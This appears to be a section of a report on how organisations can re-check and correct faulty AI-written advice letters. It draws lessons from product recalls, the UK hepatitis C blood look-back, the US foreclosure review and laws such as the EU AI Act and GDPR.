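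For some users, any correction would come too late. Inland Fireworks, an Australian company, asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of its fireworks. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), the company emailed its application one day before the deadline, but the address ChatGPT had given it didn't exist. The commissioner refused to allow more time. A correction would have had to arrive within about a day to help, which is faster than any look-back works.

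### When to warn people before checking

People have a strong claim to know about a mistake in their own case, but a warning also reaches people whose advice was sound.

Suppose a warning about the advice letters costs $1 to send and takes up $20 worth of the recipient's time and peace of mind, and that half of those with a wrong letter then get it corrected before any harm is done:

| Who gets a warning | Cost, including worry | Harm prevented |
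|---|---|---|
| 20,000 high-stakes recipients | $420,000 | $5 million |
| 180,000 routine recipients | $3.78 million | $100,000 |

Warning is clearly worthwhile for the high-stakes recipients but not for the routine ones. Reading all the high-stakes letters costs about as much as warning their recipients, $400,000, but could prevent up to twice as much harm without frightening anyone whose letter was right. The auditor should therefore prefer checking when there is time. Her staff need 100 working days to read those letters, so she should immediately warn anyone whose deadline will arrive before their letter can be checked. A chatbot company that has deleted the conversations can't check them, so it can only offer a warning.

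Alarm can also lead people to do something harmful. A patient who hears that her heart-risk score was wrong may stop taking her statin, which is presumably why the MHRA told patients to continue their medicines. Even so, Richard Vautrey, a doctors' representative, told Pulse that the episode had left patients anxious. His colleague Grant Ingrams doubted that letters would be enough where the fault had changed a decision. He told Pulse that doctors would have to talk to those patients, because a computer bug should not be explained in a note about why someone is on a drug.

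NHS England's advice was a sensible compromise. Doctors were to tell every patient with a clinically significant wrong score, but could leave the less urgent conversations until the patient next came in. Organisations could similarly correct routine letters when the recipient next contacts them.

Fear of alarming people needlessly gave Michigan little reason to wait. Most of the people affected had already been accused of fraud, and many were losing part of their wages. They would have been relieved to get a letter in August 2015 saying that the state was re-checking its findings and would take no more money until it had finished.

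## Product recalls, blood look-backs and the US foreclosure review

Manufacturers, blood services and banks were re-checking their past work long before anyone used AI to write letters. Their programmes show how many people a look-back can reach and how much it can cost, while few re-checks of AI output have produced such figures.

### How a product recall works

A company that learns its product is dangerous first works out which units have the fault, usually from batch or serial numbers. It then decides whether to recall them only from wholesalers or also from the people using them. Finally, it notifies those holding the units and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund.

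The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes, which FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* describes:

| Class | What the product could do |
|---|---|
| I | a reasonable probability of serious harm to health, or death |
| II | temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | unlikely to cause harm |

A recall's class depends on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The number of units makes no difference, so recalling 50 vials that could kill someone is still a Class I recall. An organisation could sort its faulty letters the same way and put letters with a wrong appeal deadline in the top class even if only 12 people received them.

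The company has to tell the businesses it sold to promptly, and the extent of the notice should match the hazard, according to eCFR's *Recall communications*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. It may then carry out *effectiveness checks*, which means contacting recipients to find out whether the notice arrived and whether they acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* (2025) lists five levels of checking:

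| Level | Share of recipients to contact |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | more than 10% but less than 100% |
| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | none |

These percentages are a crude way to choose a sample size. If the organisation corrected all 2,000 faulty high-stakes letters, a level D check would cover only 40 recipients. Even if all 40 had received the correction, about 7% of the 2,000, or around 140 people, might not have. For 200,000 letters, the same check would require contacting 4,000 people, which is probably more than necessary.

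The company's status reports are a better model. The eCFR requires them to list separately how many recipients were notified, how many responded and how many didn't, along with the number of products returned or corrected and the results of the effectiveness checks. An organisation that kept the same counts for its correction letters would find it harder to claim that sending 2,000 letters had helped 2,000 people.

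### How many people respond

Car makers ought to do well at recalls because US states keep records of who owns each vehicle. An undated page from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, gives an average completion rate of 75%, with 83% for newer vehicles, 44% for those five to ten years old, and a still lower rate for older ones. A recall-services company's review of 2025, reported by Digital Dealer, found that completion tends to level off between 75% and 87%.

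These are averages over very different recalls. The vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, warns against comparing rates between recalls or manufacturers, partly because parts shortages can delay repairs. An owner who is warned months before the dealer can make the repair may well forget about it, and NHTSA (2025) breaks down completion rates by the length of that wait and by vehicle age.

Recalls of consumer goods do much worse. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products already in consumers' hands at about 6%. Most shops don't know who bought a toaster, and someone who paid $20 for one may not think a refund is worth the trouble.

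Recalling the letters is more like recalling cars than toasters, because the organisation has a name and address for each one. But if it corrected all 2,000 faulty high-stakes letters and only 75% of the recipients acted on the correction, the other 500 would still lose $5,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. That is more than 12 times the harm from all the errors in the routine letters combined. Once the staff have read the high-stakes letters, they could prevent more harm by phoning people who haven't replied than by reading routine letters.

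### Tracing hepatitis C through blood donors

Transfused blood cannot be recalled like a faulty car. After UK blood services began testing donations for hepatitis C in September 1991, they found that some regular donors were infected. Patients who had received those donors' earlier donations might have the virus without knowing it, because it can damage the liver for decades before causing symptoms.

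The UK began a national look-back in 1995, which worked backwards from the donors:

1. The blood service listed donors who had tested positive and found their earlier donations.
2. Hospitals searched their records for the patient who had received each donation.
3. Staff found out whether the patient was still alive and where they lived.
4. A doctor offered the patient counselling and a test.

Fewer recipients remained at each step of the programme. Some hospitals no longer had the records, and many patients had died, often of the illness that had led to the transfusion. The look-back also could not find the recipients of donors who stopped giving blood before September 1991, because those donors never had the test.

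Harris and colleagues (2002) studied how the infection progressed in 924 people whom the look-back had traced, and published the results in the BMJ. Statisticians for the UK's Infected Blood Inquiry later estimated that transfusions between 1970 and 1991 had infected about 26,800 people. The 924 are about 3% of these. That share understates the look-back's success, because the look-back could help only people still alive in 1995 and the study may not have included everyone traced. Even so, the look-back must have missed many people.

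The United States combined a similar search with advice that everyone who had received a transfusion before July 1992 should be tested. That advice could help people whose donors never came back, but only if they heard it and knew they had received a transfusion.

The two approaches have very different costs per infected person found. Suppose, using invented figures, that tracing a donation costs $100 and testing a person costs $50. Hospitals try to trace 1,000 suspect donations and link 700 to a named patient. Of those patients, 280 are alive, 200 take the test and 120 are infected. The search costs $110,000, or about $920 per infected person. If the health service instead tests 10,000 people who have had any transfusion, and 1% are infected, it spends $5,000 per infected person.

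The targeted search is cheaper, but spending more on it would not find the patients whose donors never came back to be tested. An AI look-back that starts from prompts already known to be faulty has the same problem, because it misses any prompts that nobody has examined. The only cheap way to find out whether those prompts also produced faulty letters is to check a random sample of letters from all prompts.

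### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The closest precedent for re-reading 200,000 letters is a review of American mortgage files. In 2010 it emerged that employees of several *mortgage servicers*, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, may have been signing court documents without checking them. In April 2011 federal regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to re-examine their foreclosure cases from 2009 and 2010, and later added two more servicers. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for the review.

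The main regulators were the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They wanted the consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar borrowers alike, whichever company serviced their loans. They also hoped to restore public confidence in the mortgage market.

Borrowers sent in more than 510,000 requests for review, some of them duplicates, and the consultants selected roughly 300,000 more files themselves. The regulators wanted every file checked for three risky groups, including military personnel with special legal protection. For most other loans, the consultants drew samples from categories they chose.

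### A sampling plan with no agreed error rate

The regulators told the consultants to sample with 3% precision and 95% confidence but didn't say what error rate to expect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Foreclosure Review* (2013) that eight of the 14 original reviews assumed a rate of zero, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. Some consultants therefore sampled about 100 loans per category and others about 370.

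The sample of 100 relies on the rule of three, which only works if no errors turn up. GAO describes one consultant who would investigate further after a single error. Another, working to the same instructions, would do so only after five. If the second consultant used the larger sample, their chances of looking further would be:

| Plan | If 1% of files are wrong | If 3% of files are wrong |
|---|---|---|
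| 100 files, investigate after one error | 63% | 95% |
| 370 files, investigate after five errors | 31% | 99% |

Both plans would nearly always trigger action on a category with many errors. In a category with few errors, though, a harmed borrower's chance of being found could depend on which consultant the servicer had hired. That was hard to reconcile with the aim of treating similar borrowers alike.

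The regulators also had no way to decide when a consultant had done enough. Federal Reserve staff expected the work to go on until sampling turned up no more errors. GAO objected that an error-free sample wouldn't show that the consultants had found most of the errors unless they had checked a large majority of the files. It recommended a *baseline sample*, drawn at random from all of a servicer's eligible loans. If the baseline implied 10,000 harmed borrowers and the consultant had found 2,000, the regulators would know that about 8,000 were still to be found. Most of the consultants had drawn such a sample, but the samples ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans and nobody had designed them for this purpose.

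The review standard also kept changing. Between May 2011 and October 2012, the regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance. Consultants told GAO that the changes forced them to write new test questions, retrain staff and redo files. Consultants also had to decide for themselves what counted as a "reasonable" fee, and they didn't all use the same benchmarks.

### Two billion dollars in fees

The regulators originally aimed to finish in 120 days. At a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2013, Senator Sherrod Brown said that at least two consulting firms had first expected to charge between $5 million and $8 million. A witness from the accounting firm PwC testified that his firm had charged about $190 million for U.S. Bank, $175 million for Citibank and $60 million for SunTrust. HousingWire reported that Deloitte received $465 million for JPMorgan Chase's files and that Promontory, another consultancy,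 received nearly $1 billion.

In a letter to the regulators that month, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2013) put the total at about $2 billion, with about 114,000 of more than 800,000 files reviewed, or roughly $17,500 per completed file. This overstates the cost of one file, because the fees also paid for setting up the review and for work on unfinished files. But even a tenth of that figure would be nearly 90 times the $20 that the auditor pays to have a letter read.

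Some of the files contained 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. Few letters would need this much work, but the cost would rise quickly if reviewers had to reconstruct each recipient's circumstances from a case file. An auditor should therefore time the review of a few dozen complete cases before promising a budget or a completion date.

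### An error rate that depended on one bank

When the regulators stopped most of the reviews, the consultants had finished reviewing 103,820 files, or 14% of those due for review. According to the OCC's *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014), 4.5% of the borrowers in these files were owed money. During the negotiations the regulators had used a figure of 6.5%.

Little can be inferred from either figure about the 4.4 million borrowers. JPMorgan Chase accounted for 61,181 of the completed files, mostly bankruptcy cases without errors, and only 0.6% of its files showed financial harm. If the 4.5% is right, the combined rate for all the other servicers was about 10%. Individual servicers' rates were as high as 23.9%. Several servicers had finished so few files that their rates were almost meaningless, and one had finished none.

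A random sample could have answered this question early on. If each of the original 14 consultants had begun with 1,000 randomly chosen loans, the samples would have cost about $245 million even at $17,500 per loan, roughly an eighth of what the servicers eventually spent. The samples would have estimated each servicer's error rate to within about three percentage points, and the regulators could have used those rates to decide how much more review was worthwhile.

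### Why payments replaced the review

By late 2012 the OCC expected the work to take at least another one or two years. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the consultants projected that finishing it would cost the servicers at least $2 billion more in fees, while the OCC estimated that harmed borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion.

In January 2013 the regulators announced that most of the servicers would pay borrowers instead. Fifteen of the 16 eventually agreed to provide $3.9 billion in cash and about $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. Most of them sorted borrowers into 11 categories using data they already held, such as whether the borrower had asked for a loan modification, and paid between $300 and $125,000. They generally didn't have to show that the borrower had been harmed.

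GAO criticised the regulators for not testing the assumptions behind their estimates, so it tested them itself. Using the lowest and highest error rates at any servicer, it calculated that a completed review would have paid borrowers between $0.3 billion and $3.7 billion. The cash settlement was larger than either figure, so borrowers as a group probably did better from the payments than they would have from the review. Most of them got their money by the end of 2013.

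Individual borrowers could do much worse, because many of the payments were smaller than the review would have awarded for a proven error. The categories also produced inconsistent results. GAO describes a hypothetical member of the armed forces who was legally protected against foreclosure and whose protection had not been violated. This person would receive $125,000, $3,000 or $300, depending on the servicer's records and procedures.

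The company that sent borrowers their checks made about 96,000 of them out for too little and had to send another $45 million. According to the OCC, about 500,000 of the 3.9 million checks from the main fund initially came back as undeliverable. Staff looked for new addresses and reissued nearly all the returned or expired checks at least once. In its final update, OCC (2017) reported that more than $3.2 billion, over 90% of the money, had reached more than 3.6 million borrowers. About $270 million had gone to state authorities, where borrowers or their heirs could still claim it, and another $4 million was to follow.

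### What the two longest reviews found

OneWest, a bank with 192,199 eligible borrowers, chose to continue its review. By the end of February 2014, with the work nearly complete, its consultant had found that 10,781 borrowers were owed a total of $8.5 million. Checks from the main fund averaged about $860. Paying every eligible OneWest borrower that much would have cost about $165 million, 19 times the amount the consultant had found was owed. The comparison leaves out the consultant's fees, and OneWest's borrowers may not have been typical, but it suggests that most of the settlement money went to people whom a review would not have found to be harmed.

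OneWest's results also support putting the most serious cases first. Fifty-four military borrowers, half a percent of those owed money, were due about 35% of the total. Nearly all the rest were owed small amounts for problems such as incorrect fees.

EverBank completed most of its review and then stopped. Its consultant had found errors worth compensating in 22% of its loans, nearly all of them small fee errors, and checking the remaining fees would have caused a long delay. EverBank agreed to pay all 32,574 borrowers at least $1,050, including 25,389 with no identified harm. Checking every file first would have saved money only if it cost less than about $820 per file, so paying everyone was sensible given what the consultants were charging.

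### Batch numbers and model versions

A model version is much less informative than a batch number. A batch of medicine comes from one production run, and the number is printed on the box. Two letters from the same model version may have come from different prompts and drawn on different documents, and the version number is unlikely to appear on either. A provenance record that also lists the source documents would give the organisation something closer to a batch. Without one, it would struggle to trace the affected letters, just as a hospital that has lost its transfusion records would struggle to trace the patients who received infected blood.

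Even with a good record, a fault in the system doesn't mean that every item is faulty. In the example, 97% of the AI system's letters need no repair. A badly designed brake, by contrast, is in every car of that model. But some vehicle recalls also include vehicles without the defect. Car makers must estimate for NHTSA what share of the recalled vehicles contain the defect, and it can be well below 100%. They still recall the whole group when a free inspection is a small burden compared with the crash it could prevent.

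The hepatitis C look-back falls between the product recall and the foreclosure review. Not every recipient of a suspect donation caught the virus, but the risk was high enough to justify contacting all of them, and a single blood test could show who was infected. There is seldom such a test for errors in advice letters. But when one bad instruction has put the same false deadline into every letter from a template, the product recall is a good model.

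### Silent edits and copies that stay in use

Fixing a recalled physical product requires transporting it or sending someone to it, but software can often be fixed without either. GAO found in 2024 that more vehicle recalls could be completed with over-the-air updates, which change a car's software remotely. A company can similarly correct an AI-written web page, and every later visitor sees the corrected version without doing anything.

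AI output is easier to fix than a recalled product, but a silent edit doesn't help people who already acted on the old page, and it may make things worse for them. Someone who goes back to check a deadline will find a different date and may think she misread it. If she later has to explain why she applied late, she may have no evidence that the page was ever wrong. The company should date the correction, say what changed and keep the old version.

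An organisation can't edit letters it has already sent, or copies that other people have made. A recipient may have forwarded the advice to her brother, or a charity may have quoted it in a leaflet. A product recall covers a limited number of objects, but a wrong paragraph can be copied any number of times, and the organisation can't count the copies. It can ask recipients to pass the correction on, and it can search the web for distinctive phrases, but it can't give a reliable completion rate for the copies.

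Blood look-backs are a better comparison here than product recalls. The hospitals were looking for people who might have been harmed, so that a doctor could test and treat them, rather than trying to get anything back. An organisation correcting old advice has much the same task.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has a recall duty for *high-risk* systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, credit or asylum. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

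These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

When Article 20 applies, it will cover the system but not its past output. The Act defines a recall as getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider could do all of this while wrong decisions still affected thousands of people. Article 20 doesn't require anyone to re-check those decisions or notify the people affected.

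The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would help someone who wanted to re-check past output. But providers and deployers need only store the logs for six months unless another law requires longer. Six months would be too short for a fault like Michigan's, which ran for 22 months.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to covering past output. It gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. The organisation must then tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If an AI system wrongly recorded that a woman had missed three payments, she could have the record corrected, and the organisation would have to tell any credit agency it had sent the record to. The right helps much less with general advice that contains no false fact about her.

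In the United States, many states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger that the seller discovers after the sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, says that a reasonable seller would give a warning if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk, and they are probably unaware of the danger.
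- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Any organisation with a backlog could sensibly ask these questions. The auditor could answer yes to all four for the high-stakes letters, but would probably answer no to the last for the routine ones. The legal duty, however, usually covers injury to people and damage to property. Someone who missed a benefit payment because of a bad letter has lost only money, so she would probably need another legal claim. Under the *Restatement*, sellers also have no general duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, although a seller who starts a recall voluntarily must do so with reasonable care.

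It is also uncertain whether AI advice is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product and found that the publisher had no duty to check them. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is more like the text of a book than a faulty brake.

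That argument may not always succeed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas expressed in it. If other courts draw the same line, a company might have to warn users about a flaw in how its chatbot works but not about a particular wrong answer.

For now, narrower rules do more to get past output checked. The Illinois judge in the Goldberg Segalla case expected lawyers who discover invalid research to review the rest, and the FTC made DoNotPay email its former customers. A regulator that wants an organisation to re-check old AI output could issue a similar order specifying which outputs to check, what standard to apply and whom to notify.
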